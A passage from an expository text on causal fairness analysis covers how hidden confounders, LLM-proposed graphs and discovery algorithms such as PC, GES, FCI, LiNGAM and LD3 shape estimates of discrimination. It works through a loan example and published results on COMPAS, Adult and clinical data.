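The records look the same as before. For example, 25% of the applicants in group 0 without a secure job have a good history, so in a poorer region their approval rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2, as under the original rule. An analyst who used the template would still find a bonus of 5 points for belonging to group 1, but the lender gives 9. The analyst would also find an effect through jobs of 0.08, but the true effect is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total effect is 0.13 in both cases.

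This agrees with a general result from Plečko and Bareinboim. If M and Y share a hidden cause, the analyst can still compute the total effect and the spurious part, but not the direct and indirect effects. Splitting M into its separate variables sometimes solves the problem, if the analyst knows which of them the hidden cause affects. If A and Y share a hidden cause, splitting M does not help, and the analyst cannot compute any of these quantities from the records.

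Ignoring the order of the mediators also limits which effects an analyst can separate. To measure how much of the pay gap runs through education alone, the analyst has to specify whether education affects the type of job, and the template does not contain that arrow.

Selection into the data also makes the graph harder to draw. A baby's sex has almost nothing to do with its race, so if the two are associated among government employees, the likely reason is who ends up in government work. Plečko and Bareinboim analyse a version of the template in which A and Z affect whether a person enters the dataset. The formulas and the numbers stay the same, but the spurious part now reflects who got into the data instead of a shared history. This result does not cover selection that also depends on M or Y, as when a lender keeps files only on applicants with secure jobs.

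### Graphs proposed by language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how the world works, so researchers have begun asking them for causal graphs. They typically give the model only the names and descriptions of the variables. They can ask about every pair, which takes 190 requests for 20 variables, or use breadth-first search, which takes fewer. In breadth-first search, they first ask which variables have no causes in the dataset and then ask what each variable affects.

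Researchers score a proposed graph by comparing it with a reference graph that they treat as correct. The usual measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of arrows in the reference graph that the method found.

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, improved the breadth-first method by using statistics from the data to choose which pairs of variables to ask GPT-4 about. On Child, a published 20-variable graph about heart disease in newborns, their method reached an F1 of 0.533, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. But they tuned its settings over 1,000 trials against the correct graph, which an analyst with a new dataset does not have. On a 221-variable graph about nerve pain, the method found only 7.5% of the true arrows.

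Zanna and Sano then used several methods to draw graphs for the Adult data and calculated the total effect of the sensitive attributes (age, sex and race) on income. The pairwise method gave 0.3892, the ordinary breadth-first method gave 0.0001, and their own method gave 0.0077, though its graph missed race. Nobody has the true graph for Adult, so we can't tell which figure is closest, but an auditor could have reported a large effect or almost none, depending on the method.

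Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested whether a model does better when it considers whole graphs. Their program prompts the model for three whole graphs, ranks them by a fixed formula that gives higher scores to graphs without cycles, and has the model merge the best two. The model then edits the merged graph, and the program removes any remaining cycles. They ran this method and two older ones five times each on Child and on an 11-variable graph about Alzheimer's disease.

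They also checked the effect of sex on cognitive test scores. In the Alzheimer's reference graph, this effect runs only through brain volume and is clearly negative (−0.572, with a 95% interval from −0.695 to −0.440). For each proposed graph, they estimated the effect from the same 100 simulated patients and recorded whether it was negative, positive or indistinguishable from zero.

| Method | Average F1, Alzheimer's | Average F1, Child | Runs with the right verdict on sex |
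|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 0.586 | 0.223 | 1 of 5 |
| Breadth-first | 0.653 | 0.127 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 0.691 | 0.298 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the best graphs overall never got the effect of sex right. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows out of sex, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence of fairness. The editing step caused much of this error. Under instructions to remove weakly justified arrows, the model deleted the arrow out of sex in three of the four runs where the merged graph still had one. Omitting one of the 19 arrows lowers F1 only slightly, but it sets the effect to zero regardless of the data. Pairwise questioning tended to make the opposite error, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs.

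The F1 advantage is tentative because none of the differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Nagesh and colleagues also used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models. They suggest keeping arrows that start at sensitive attributes unless the language model gives a reason to delete them. The Standard Fairness Model goes further by automatically drawing an arrow from A to every mediator, so a language model that only sorts the variables cannot delete any of these arrows.

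Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on this task. They gave each model a sensitive attribute and a shuffled list of other variables, and asked it to pick out the background variables and put the rest in causal order. They used twelve cases, including hiring, lending and content moderation, each in five shuffled versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference exactly in 51 of 60 answers (85%), and the best open-weight model, Gemma 4-31B, did so in 36 (60%).

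Six of GPT-6 Astra's nine mismatches would not affect a split into direct, indirect and spurious parts, because they concerned only the order of the mediators, such as whether the type of employer determines working hours or the reverse. The other three would affect the split. In a case about a platform that removes posts, with the author's language as A, the model put the content of the message in Z, while the reference graph has it in M. Okanović and colleagues consider both placements defensible, since "content" can mean the idea before it is put into words or the words the author writes. They recommend that a user or expert review the model's proposal.

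A language model's agreement with a reference graph is weaker evidence than it seems. Nagesh and colleagues note that Child and other textbook graphs may be in the models' training data. GPT-4o mini's low scores on Child suggest that it had not memorised that graph, but a larger model might have. For COMPAS and Adult, a model may repeat a graph from a published paper. That graph is itself a set of assumptions, and repeating it would not independently confirm them. Ten of the twelve cases that Okanović and colleagues used began as drafts written with a language model's help. People revised and reviewed the drafts, but some of the agreement may still reflect conventions that language models share.

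None of these three studies tests whether social stereotypes influence the graphs. If a stereotype led a model to add an arrow from ethnicity to loan repayment, the data could still show that the effect is close to zero. A stereotype that changes how the model sorts a variable is harder to detect. For example, a model trained mostly on texts that describe segregation as a matter of preference might put region in Z. But if landlords had kept group 0 out of the prosperous regions, the estimated total effect would be too low, and the lender's records would not reveal the mistake.

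## Learning the causal graph from data

Data can rule out some causal graphs, because each graph implies that certain variables are independent. In the loan example, no arrow joins region and job security, so any association between them must come through ethnic group. The graph therefore implies that people of the same group are equally likely to have a secure job wherever they live. If the records showed otherwise, the graph would be wrong. Causal discovery works in the opposite direction, from the independences in the data to the graphs that could have produced them.

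### The assumptions

The reasoning only works under assumptions, which Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) set out in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*.

Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. An association that remains after holding those causes fixed is therefore a sign of a causal connection. The condition can fail when the way people enter a dataset creates an association, as with sex and race among government employees. A discovery algorithm will then draw a line between sex and race even though neither affects the other.

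Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel out. The lender described earlier takes 16 points off every applicant in group 1 and so approves 48% of both groups. Group and approval are independent in its records, so a discovery algorithm would return a graph in which group has no direct effect on approval. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but a lender that adjusts its rule until the approval rates match will produce it.

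Many algorithms also assume that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Suppose, as in the previous section, that employers and the lender both check credit histories, which the records omit, but that the lender drops its 9-point bonus for group 1 and ignores ethnic group. Among applicants with the same region and job status, those in group 1 are less likely to have a good credit history, so their approval rate is now 4 points lower. An algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes would wrongly report that the lender discriminates directly against group 1.

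### Running the PC algorithm by hand

PC, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest discovery algorithms. It first determines which variables to join, then the direction of the arrows. With unlimited records from the original lender, it would proceed as follows.

1. Join every pair of variables with a line. Four variables give six lines: A–Z, A–M, A–Y, Z–M, Z–Y and M–Y.
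2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. None are. Even region and job security go together slightly: 38% of applicants have both advantages, compared with the 36% that independence would give.
3. Hold one other variable fixed and test again. Among applicants of the same group, region and job security are independent, so Z–M goes. PC keeps a note that it had to hold A fixed to separate them.
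4. Hold two other variables fixed. Applicants with the same region and job status still have approval rates that differ by 5 points between the groups, so A–Y stays, as do the other four lines.
5. Look for colliders. Z and M both have a line to Y but none to each other. If Y were a cause of either, PC would have had to hold Y fixed to separate them. It did not, so Y must be a collider, with the arrows Z → Y and M → Y. PC did have to hold A fixed, so A is not a collider of Z and M.
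6. Work out which other directions follow. Suppose the arrow between A and Y ran from Y to A. Since Z affects Y, an arrow from A to Z would complete a cycle, so the arrow would have to run from Z to A. The same goes for M. But then A would be a collider of Z and M, which the previous step excluded. The arrow therefore runs from A to Y.

Meek (1995), in *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge*, proved that four rules of this kind are enough to find every edge direction that follows from the independences and the analyst's background knowledge.

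No rule applies to A–Z or A–M. Three graphs remain, each with arrows from A, Z and M to Y:

| Arrows among A, Z and M | Role of region (Z) | Role of job (M) | Direct effect of group | Total effect of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z ← A → M | Mediator | Mediator | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Z → A → M | Confounder | Mediator | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| M → A → Z | Mediator | Confounder | 0.05 | 0.13 |

These graphs form an equivalence class, meaning they imply exactly the same independences, so independence tests cannot tell them apart. Two graphs are equivalent if they have the same lines and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no line between them. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran PC on 100,000 simulated records from a known graph with seven arrows. PC found all seven lines but could give a direction to only four, and more records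 would not have helped. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that PC and similar algorithms also frequently failed to produce a single graph for a real dataset, the Adult income data.

The equivalence class is still enough to answer some questions. Ethnic group has a direct effect of 0.05 in all three loan graphs, and only its total effect differs between them.

### Adding the order of events

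An analyst can add the order of events by giving the algorithm tiers like those in the previous section, which forbid arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. In the loan example, people belong to an ethnic group before they have a job, so the arrow must run from A to M. This eliminates the graph M → A → Z and leaves two graphs, with total effects of 0.21 and 0.13.

In an example from *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023), independences alone give a direction to two of seven lines, and sorting the variables into three tiers raises this to six. Two of the four extra directions come straight from the tiers, and the other two follow because the opposite direction would create a collider that the data exclude. A line between two variables in the same tier can still lack a direction. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) makes explicit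 that tiers also don't show whether two variables should have a line between them.

Putting region in a later tier than ethnic group, on the grounds that people have their ethnicity from birth and their present address comes later, can produce the wrong total effect. In the original example, group and region are associated because of where earlier generations settled. That is a hidden common cause, and PC assumes there are none. It therefore treats anything that comes after ethnicity and is associated with it as an effect of ethnicity, unless another recorded variable accounts for the association. With region in the later tier, PC has to draw an arrow from group to region, which gives a total effect of 0.21. The correct figure is 0.13, which comes from the graph with an arrow from region to group (Z to A), even though moving house does not change anyone's ethnicity. An analyst who suspects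 a shared history should leave group and region in the same tier and report both totals.

### How many records the direct arrow needs

PC tests whether two variables are independent and removes the line between them if the test finds no significant association. A small effect in a small sample will therefore often disappear from the graph.

The line between ethnic group and approval depends on a difference of 5 points among applicants with the same region and job status. There are four combinations of region and job. For each one, let w₁ and w₀ be the shares of all records that fall in that combination and belong to group 1 and group 0, and let p be the combination's overall approval rate. The average strength of evidence that each record adds is approximately

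w₁w₀ / (w₁ + w₀) × 0.05² / (p(1 − p)).

For applicants with a secure job in a prosperous region, w₁ is 0.28, w₀ is 0.10 and p is 0.837, which gives 0.00135. The other three combinations give 0.00056, 0.00050 and 0.00038, for a total of 0.00279. For a chi-squared test with four such comparisons at the 0.01 level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this total multiplied by the number of records must reach about 16.75. The lender's auditor therefore needs 16.75 / 0.00279 ≈ 6,000 records. A test that pools the four comparisons into one would need about 4,500.

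With 1,000 records, the chi-squared test would detect the direct effect only about 8% of the time. In the other samples, PC would usually draw no arrow from group to approval, and the auditor might conclude that the lender does not discriminate directly. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Humility* that a missing arrow is not evidence that there is no effect.

Small samples can also produce false arrows. The association between region and job security is so weak that PC would miss it nearly half the time with 1,000 records. It would then remove the line between them (Z–M) before testing with ethnic group (A) held fixed, so it would not record that A separates them. Since A has lines to both, PC would treat it as a collider and draw arrows from region and job security to ethnic group. An analyst can delete these arrows afterwards, but they may already have affected the direction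 of other arrows in the graph. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) distinguishes this kind of repair from using the order of events during the search, which prevents PC from drawing an arrow from job security to ethnic group at all.

### Scoring whole graphs with GES

Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, replaces the separate tests with a score for the whole graph. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

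score = log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of quantities the analyst must estimate to use the graph, and n is the number of records. Adding arrows never worsens the fit, so without a penalty the graph with the most arrows would always win.

GES starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, until no addition helps. It then removes arrows one at a time for as long as removals raise the score. In the loan data, it would first join job security and approval, which have the strongest association, and then join group and region. Equivalent graphs get the same score, so GES moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs. Under nearly the same assumptions as PC and with enough data, it ends at the same class, so it would also leave A–Z and A–M without a direction.

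The penalty makes GES less likely to detect small effects. Without an arrow from group to approval, the model has four approval rates, one for each combination of region and job. With the arrow it has eight, which increases the penalty by 2 ln n. At 6,000 records, the arrow improves the log-likelihood by about 10 on average but increases the penalty by about 17, so GES would usually leave it out. The improvement matches the increase in the penalty only at roughly 12,000 records. Between 6,000 and 12,000 records, PC will usually find direct discrimination at this lender and GES will often miss it, even though both are working correctly.

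### Allowing for hidden causes with FCI

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) extends PC to allow for unrecorded common causes, and it sometimes finds evidence of one. Suppose an employer gives applicants a written test and an interview, and the two scores are associated. Schooling is associated with the test score but not the interview score, while age is associated with the interview score but not the test score. If the test score affected the interview score, schooling would also be associated with the interview score. If the interview score affected the test score, age would also be associated with the test score. Neither association exists, so something unrecorded must affect both scores.

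FCI marks its conclusions at the ends of each line. An arrowhead at a variable means it does not cause the variable at the other end, and a small circle means the data do not determine whether it does.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X causes Y, or they share a hidden cause, or both |
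| X o–o Y | The data do not settle the direction or exclude a hidden cause |

For the loan data, FCI returns A o→ Y where PC returned A → Y. It also puts circles at the region and job security ends of their edges to approval, and at both ends of A–Z and A–M. This result is weaker, but it is also consistent with the lender that ignores ethnic group and checks an unrecorded credit history.

The order of events helps less when there may be hidden causes. Because jobs come after ethnic group, they can't affect it, but a hidden cause could still explain the association between the two. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) shows how to combine tiers, which group variables by their order, with graphs that allow for hidden causes.

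### Using the shape of the noise with LiNGAM

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can find the direction of an arrow when independence tests cannot. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, and that the noise is non-Gaussian and independent of those causes.

Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X + noise, with noise that is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predicting Y from X gives errors with the same spread at every value of X. Predicting X from Y gives errors whose spread varies, because X could be anywhere from 0 to 1 when Y is 1, but must lie between 0 and 0.2 when Y is 0.2. Only the correct direction, from X to Y, gives errors that are independent of the predictor. With Gaussian variables, the errors are independent in both directions, so they can't be used to tell which direction is correct.

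DirectLiNGAM, a common version, uses the clue to put the variables in causal order. It finds the variable that behaves most like a cause of all the others, subtracts its effect from them, and repeats. It then estimates the weight of each possible arrow and drops those close to zero. On Binkytė and colleagues' simulated data with uniform noise, the method recovered all seven arrows and their directions. With Gaussian noise it got the graph wrong, and its output didn't show that any directions were uncertain because, unlike PC, it gives every line a direction.

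Fairness datasets rarely meet LiNGAM's conditions, because they mix continuous variables such as age with categories such as race and yes-or-no outcomes such as loan approval. In the loan example, an applicant from group 1 with both advantages has an 85% chance of approval, so the error is either 0.15 or −0.85. An applicant from group 0 with neither advantage has a 20% chance, so the error is either 0.8 or −0.2. The possible errors therefore depend on the causes even when the direction is right, which violates the assumption of independent noise. For this reason, Binkytė and colleagues did not apply LiNGAM to COMPAS or Adult. Glymour and colleagues point out that sorting a continuous variable into categories can also destroy the asymmetry, as when a dataset records ages in ten-year bands.

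### Suppes-Bayes networks

Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, designed a method specifically for finding discrimination. The method uses the philosopher Patrick Suppes's account of causation, in which a cause comes before its effect and makes the effect more probable. Each value of an attribute has its own node in the graph, so "group 1" and "group 0" are separate nodes, as are "approved" and "refused".

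The analyst supplies the order of the attributes. The method draws a candidate arrow from one node to another if the order allows it and the first makes the second more probable. It then uses the Bayesian information criterion to remove arrows that add too little to the fit. The weight of each remaining arrow is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent.

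The weight of an arrow from "group 1" to "approved" would be 0.69 − 0.48 = 0.21, which is the raw gap rather than the direct effect of 0.05. The pruning step may remove an arrow that other variables explain, but the weight of any remaining arrow still includes the influence of everything associated with group membership.

Bonchi and colleagues measure discrimination by starting many random walks at a group's node, with each walk more likely to follow heavier arrows. The group's score is the share of walks that reach the unfavourable decision before the favourable one. The construction of the network may explain why they report very strong, "almost binary" signals. In the loan data, belonging to group 0 raises the probability of living in a poorer region, having an insecure job and being refused a loan, and the first two also raise the probability of refusal. Every walk from group 0 therefore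 ends in refusal and the score is 1, although the lender approves 48% of the group. A much smaller gap between the groups would give the same score, as long as the arrows pointed the same way.

Bonchi and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the method finds the correct network if the analyst's order is correct and complete and an effect occurs only when all its causes are present. The lender violates the second condition because it approves a fifth of the applicants who have no advantage.

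### Looking only for the causes of the outcome: LD3

Many fairness questions do not need a full graph. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) simplifies the task by learning the arrows between clusters of variables instead of single variables. In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024) look only at the arrows into the outcome, which are enough to tell whether a sensitive attribute has a direct effect. Their algorithm, LD3, sorts the recorded variables other than A and Y as follows.

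1. Set aside any variable that is independent of both A and Y.
2. Set aside any variable whose association with Y disappears when A is held fixed. Its only connection to the outcome is through A.
3. List separately any variable that is independent of A overall but associated with A among people with the same outcome. This is the pattern that a collider produces, so the variable affects Y without being connected to A in any other way.
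4. Test each variable that is left for an association with Y, holding fixed A, the separate list and all the other variables that are left. If the association remains, the variable is a direct cause of Y.
5. Test each variable on the separate list in a similar way, holding fixed A, the direct causes already found and the rest of the list.
6. Test whether A and Y are independent when the direct causes from step 4 are held fixed. If they are not, A is itself a direct cause.

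Each variable needs at most five tests, and A needs one more at the end, so ten variables need at most 51 tests. The number of tests for PC can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

In the loan example, region and job security pass through the first three steps, and step 4 identifies both as direct causes of approval. The last step then compares the groups' approval rates among applicants with the same region and job status. PC makes the same comparison, so LD3 also needs about 6,000 records to find the 5-point bonus reliably. LD3 cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator either, so it cannot determine whether region belongs in Z or M.

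Besides the Markov condition and faithfulness, LD3's guarantee requires that the outcome not affect any other recorded variable and that the data include every direct cause of the outcome. The guarantee still holds if other variables are hidden. For example, the data can omit the settlement history that links group and region, but not a credit history that the lender checks.

### What LD3 found in two real datasets

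Maasch and colleagues first applied LD3 to the COMPAS records of 6,150 people, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. They compared it with PC and with LDECC, an earlier local method, at three significance levels. All three algorithms identified race as a direct cause of the tool's risk score. The researchers had no complete list of the score's true causes to check the results against, but the developer has stated that the tool uses juvenile delinquency. Only LD3 identified juvenile delinquency as a direct cause, and it did so at every significance level.

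The results differed more when the outcome was whether a person reoffended within two years. Maasch and colleagues used the causes each algorithm found to estimate a controlled direct effect of race, which is its effect with the mediators held at fixed values. The effect was never close to significant with LD3's causes (p = 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77), but it switched between highly significant and not significant with those from PC and LDECC.

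The finding about the risk score does not prove that the tool uses race. LD3 would draw the same arrow if the tool used an input that is correlated with race but missing from ProPublica's data. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that those data alone cannot rule this out.

The other application examined the effect of sex on access to liver transplants in the United States, using records of 21,101 adult patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. LD3 found a direct effect of sex on whether a patient received a liver in both periods and under every setting. It also identified factors that the allocation policy uses, including age, region and the score for severity of liver disease. PC and LDECC also found a direct effect of sex but usually missed some of those factors. PC's graph also included arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age, which are plainly wrong. These errors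 make LD3's graph more believable, but its result for sex still depends on the records containing everything that directly affects who gets a liver.

On COMPAS, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long as LD3 on average. On the transplant data, PC took 2,295 to 5,870 times as long as LD3 and ran 479 to 1,021 times as many tests. The number of tests is the more informative comparison, since running time also depends on how efficient the code is. Running fewer tests also leaves fewer chances for a wrong result to cause errors later in the search.

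### Local equivalence classes

Loranchet and Assaad (2026), in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery*, adapt PC to a local search. Their algorithm starts at the outcome, tests which variables to join to it, and then moves outwards to the neighbours of those variables, one step at a time. At each distance from the outcome, the tests leave a local equivalence class, which contains all the graphs that agree on the independences tested so far. These graphs can still differ in the parts that the search has not reached.

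A local search can link two variables that have no direct connection, making them false neighbours. To separate two variables, PC may have to hold fixed a neighbour of either one, but a search around the outcome holds fixed only the outcome's neighbours. Loranchet and Assaad prove that any false neighbour must be a direct or indirect effect of the variable under study. If the outcome comes last in time, it has no effects in the data, so it has no false neighbours if the tests are error-free.

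Their search stops as soon as it can determine whether the controlled direct effect is computable. Computing the effect requires every line at the outcome to have a direction. The loan example meets this requirement because all three lines at Y point to it, and the unresolved A–Z line does not matter. The search also stops if it finds that some line at the outcome can never get a direction, however much more of the graph it explores.

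Loranchet and Assaad evaluated their method on simulated graphs of 10 to 200 variables, with 5,000 records each. It generally needed the fewest tests, especially on large graphs. When the direct effect was computable, the method nearly always classified it correctly. When the effect was not computable, every method they tried, including their own, classified it correctly less than half the time. The algorithms thus tend to give arrows directions that the data do not support, so a complete set of arrows does not show that the search succeeded.

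Loranchet and Assaad also searched for the causes of diabetes in French health data from 101 administrative departments. Their method selected chronic kidney disease and vascular disease, as PC did, but used 170 tests compared with PC's 1,613. This agreement does not show that the two diseases cause diabetes, since kidney disease is commonly a complication of it. The researchers say that data like these cannot establish causes. Unlike LD3, their method assumes no hidden common causes anywhere in the data, although it needs faithfulness to hold only near the outcome.

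They also warn that, with any discovery method, confidence intervals can be wrong if an analyst uses the same records to choose a graph and to estimate an effect from it, because chance patterns that affected the choice of graph will also affect the estimate. The simplest remedy is to split the records in two. The lender's auditor would then need 12,000 records, with 6,000 to find the direct arrow and 6,000 to measure it.

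## Checking how much the verdict depends on the graph

In the loan example, the total effect is either 0.13 or 0.21, depending on a single undecided arrow. Real datasets tend to have several undecided arrows, and different discovery algorithms may even join different variables. To measure how much this matters, Binkytė and colleagues learned graphs from the COMPAS and Adult data with PC, FCI, GES and Suppes-Bayes networks. Where an algorithm left a line without a direction, they estimated the effects under every direction that added no new collider.

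They also divided the indirect effect in two. They treated some mediators as "redlining" variables, or stand-ins for the sensitive attribute, and others as "explaining" variables, which they considered acceptable reasons for a difference. An indirect path with at least one explaining variable counts as explained, and the effect along the other indirect paths counts as indirect discrimination.

### Race and reoffending in COMPAS

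The COMPAS variables were race, sex, age, the number of prior offences and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. The outcome is recorded reoffending rather than the tool's risk score, so an effect of race here does not show that the tool is unfair. Race, sex and age were all in the first tier, so the algorithms could draw arrows among them in any direction.

The total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. It equals the raw gap of 0.125 when race affects both age and sex, because nothing then confounds race and reoffending. It falls to 0.050 when age and sex are confounders, because the analyst then compares people of the same age and sex, which leaves only the direct path and the path through prior offences.

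Only FCI's graph allows the bottom figure. In the PC and GES graphs, arrows from both age and sex to race would make race a new collider, which the data exclude. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as background variables when they analyse COMPAS, so an auditor who agrees with them would have to reject every graph that PC and GES allow.

Indirect discrimination, with age and sex as redlining variables and prior offences as an explaining one, changed sign:

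| Directions of the arrows | PC | GES |
|---|---|---|
| Race → age, race → sex | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Age → race, race → sex | −0.064 | 0 |
| Race → age, sex → race | −0.018 | −0.018 |

Under PC, reversing the arrow between race and age turns indirect discrimination against Black defendants into indirect discrimination in their favour. The reversal removes the path through age and makes the analyst compare people of the same age. Under GES, indirect discrimination drops to zero because race has no redlining path to reoffending. It is also zero under FCI and the Suppes-Bayes network.

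Binkytė and colleagues call the change of sign an example of Simpson's paradox, but the change is suspiciously large. Once age is treated as a confounder, sex is the only redlining mediator left, and the effect through it is roughly the difference in the groups' shares of men multiplied by the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates. If men reoffended 20 percentage points more often than women, the shares of men would have to differ by 32 percentage points to produce 0.064. It is also odd that age alone and sex alone both give negative figures while the two together give a large positive one. Estimation error or strong interactions may have contributed, as well as the change to the arrow.

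A more basic problem is that each of PC's three figures requires an arrow between race and sex, and neither direction is believable. The association between them more likely comes from which people were included in the dataset.

The graphs from PC and FCI also had an arrow from race to reoffending, indicating a direct effect, while those from GES and the Suppes-Bayes network did not. GES penalises extra arrows heavily, as the loan example showed, so it may have omitted this one only because the effect is small.

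### Sex and income in Adult

For Adult, which has 32,561 records, the total effect of sex on having an income above $50,000 ranged from 0.157 to 0.196. Both figures come from GES graphs that differ only in the direction of the arrow between sex and age. If sex affects age, nothing confounds sex and income, so the whole raw gap of 0.196 is an effect of sex. If age affects sex, the analyst compares men and women of the same age, which reduces the effect to 0.157 and makes the other 0.039 of the gap spurious.

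Only the Suppes-Bayes network had a direct arrow from sex to income, so the direct effect was zero under the other three methods. That arrow is weak evidence of a direct effect, because the method builds its network from raw differences in probability.

The estimates differed most for indirect discrimination, with age and marital status treated as redlining variables and education as an explaining variable. With age as a confounder, indirect discrimination was as low as −0.003 under the PC and FCI graphs, but 0.119 under the GES graph. In the GES graph, the only indirect path from sex to income runs through marital status, so the whole indirect effect counts as discrimination. The PC and FCI graphs also have paths through education, which count as explained, and the explained part is 0.132. Adding the two parts gives 0.129 for PC and FCI and 0.119 for GES. The total effect through mediators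 is therefore nearly the same in all three graphs, and the main difference is how much of it counts as discrimination.

If sex affects age instead, a second redlining path opens through age, and indirect discrimination under PC and FCI rises to as much as 0.184.

### An expert's graph and a learned one

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues compared learned graphs with one they drew up with a medical expert. They used the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome.

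The expert graph joins 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, a version of LiNGAM found 10 of the 27 (37%), PC and FCI each found 7, and GES found 6. The researchers then estimated the effects of gender under the expert graph and under FCI's:

| | Expert graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect effect | −4.48% | +5.03% |
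| Standard deviation | above 39% | below 10% |

Both effects change sign, but neither direct effect is distinguishable from zero, which is unsurprising with only 299 patients. If a third of them died, even a simple comparison of death rates between two equal halves would have a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

The choice of graph affected the variables' roles more clearly. In FCI's graph, the only mediator was ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other variable moved from the indirect effect to the spurious part. Requiring the graph to follow the order of events would have prevented much of this, since a patient's sex comes before any blood test.

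The expert graph is not a reliable standard either, so the 37% is best read as agreement with one expert's opinion. Nagesh and colleagues drew the graph after the data was collected, relying on one expert and the published literature. It also contains cycles, which are medically plausible, since heart failure can worsen kidney disease, which can cause anaemia, which makes the heart work harder. But the algorithms assume there are no cycles, so none of them could have recovered all of the graph's arrows.

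### Reporting a range

When several graphs are defensible, an analyst can report the answer under each of them. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced the standard method, IDA. The procedure with background knowledge added is as follows.

1. Write down which arrows the order of events and other knowledge rule out.
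2. Run a discovery algorithm under those constraints and leave the undecided lines without a direction.
3. List every way of directing those lines that creates no cycle and no new collider.
4. Estimate the effect under each of the resulting graphs.
5. Report the smallest and largest estimates, and say which arrow separates them.

*A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains a shortcut for the third step that works for total effects. If there are no hidden causes, holding the direct causes of the attribute A fixed is enough to remove confounding, so the analyst needs to list only the possible sets of those direct causes.

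In the loan example, job security comes after ethnic group, so region is the only variable that could cause ethnic group. The estimate is 0.21 with nothing held fixed and 0.13 with region held fixed, so the auditor can report a total effect of 13 to 21 points, depending on whether group affects region.

*A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) points to a function for IDA in the software package pcalg. Some versions of IDA return the same effect more than once, with slightly different estimates. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (Guo and Perković, 2020) gives an example with four possible effects in which an older version returned more than four values. The paper's method lists each possible effect once.

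A figure is not better supported just because more graphs give it. In the loan example, two of the three graphs in the equivalence class give 0.13, but all three fit the records equally well, so 0.13 is not thereby twice as likely as 0.21.

Judged by their range across graphs, Binkytė and colleagues' estimates of total effects are fairly robust. Every graph gave a positive effect of race on reoffending and of sex on income. Their estimates of indirect discrimination are not robust, because even the sign depends on the graph.

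A range over one equivalence class still assumes that the algorithm found the right class. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) shows how to relax this assumption. The analyst repeats the search many times with small random changes to the test results, calculates a confidence interval under each graph, and reports the union of the intervals. With enough data, the union contains the true effect at least as often as the stated confidence level. The method also lets the analyst use all the records for both discovery and estimation. Ordinary intervals fail badly when analysts reuse data this way, according to simulations in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022).

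Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to predictions about individuals. They resample the records, learn a graph from each sample, and list every graph in each equivalence class. Under each graph, they calculate how often a model's decision would switch if a person's sensitive attribute were different. In a simulation with 100 resamples, requiring the attribute to come before the two other variables cut the number of graphs from 327 to 109 and the average variance of a logistic regression's scores across graphs from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

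The scores varied least, at 0.0001, when the researchers forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the variables. That constraint also lowered the share of decisions that switched. A narrow range of scores may therefore reflect a strong assumption rather than the evidence, so readers need to see the constraints along with the result.

Zanna and colleagues propose recording this information on a "Causal Card", which would list the assumptions behind a fairness claim, what the analysis leaves out, and whether the claim holds under other graphs. They want institutions to accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding and to base how strongly they act on how stable the evidence is.

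### Training a fair model with a partly known graph

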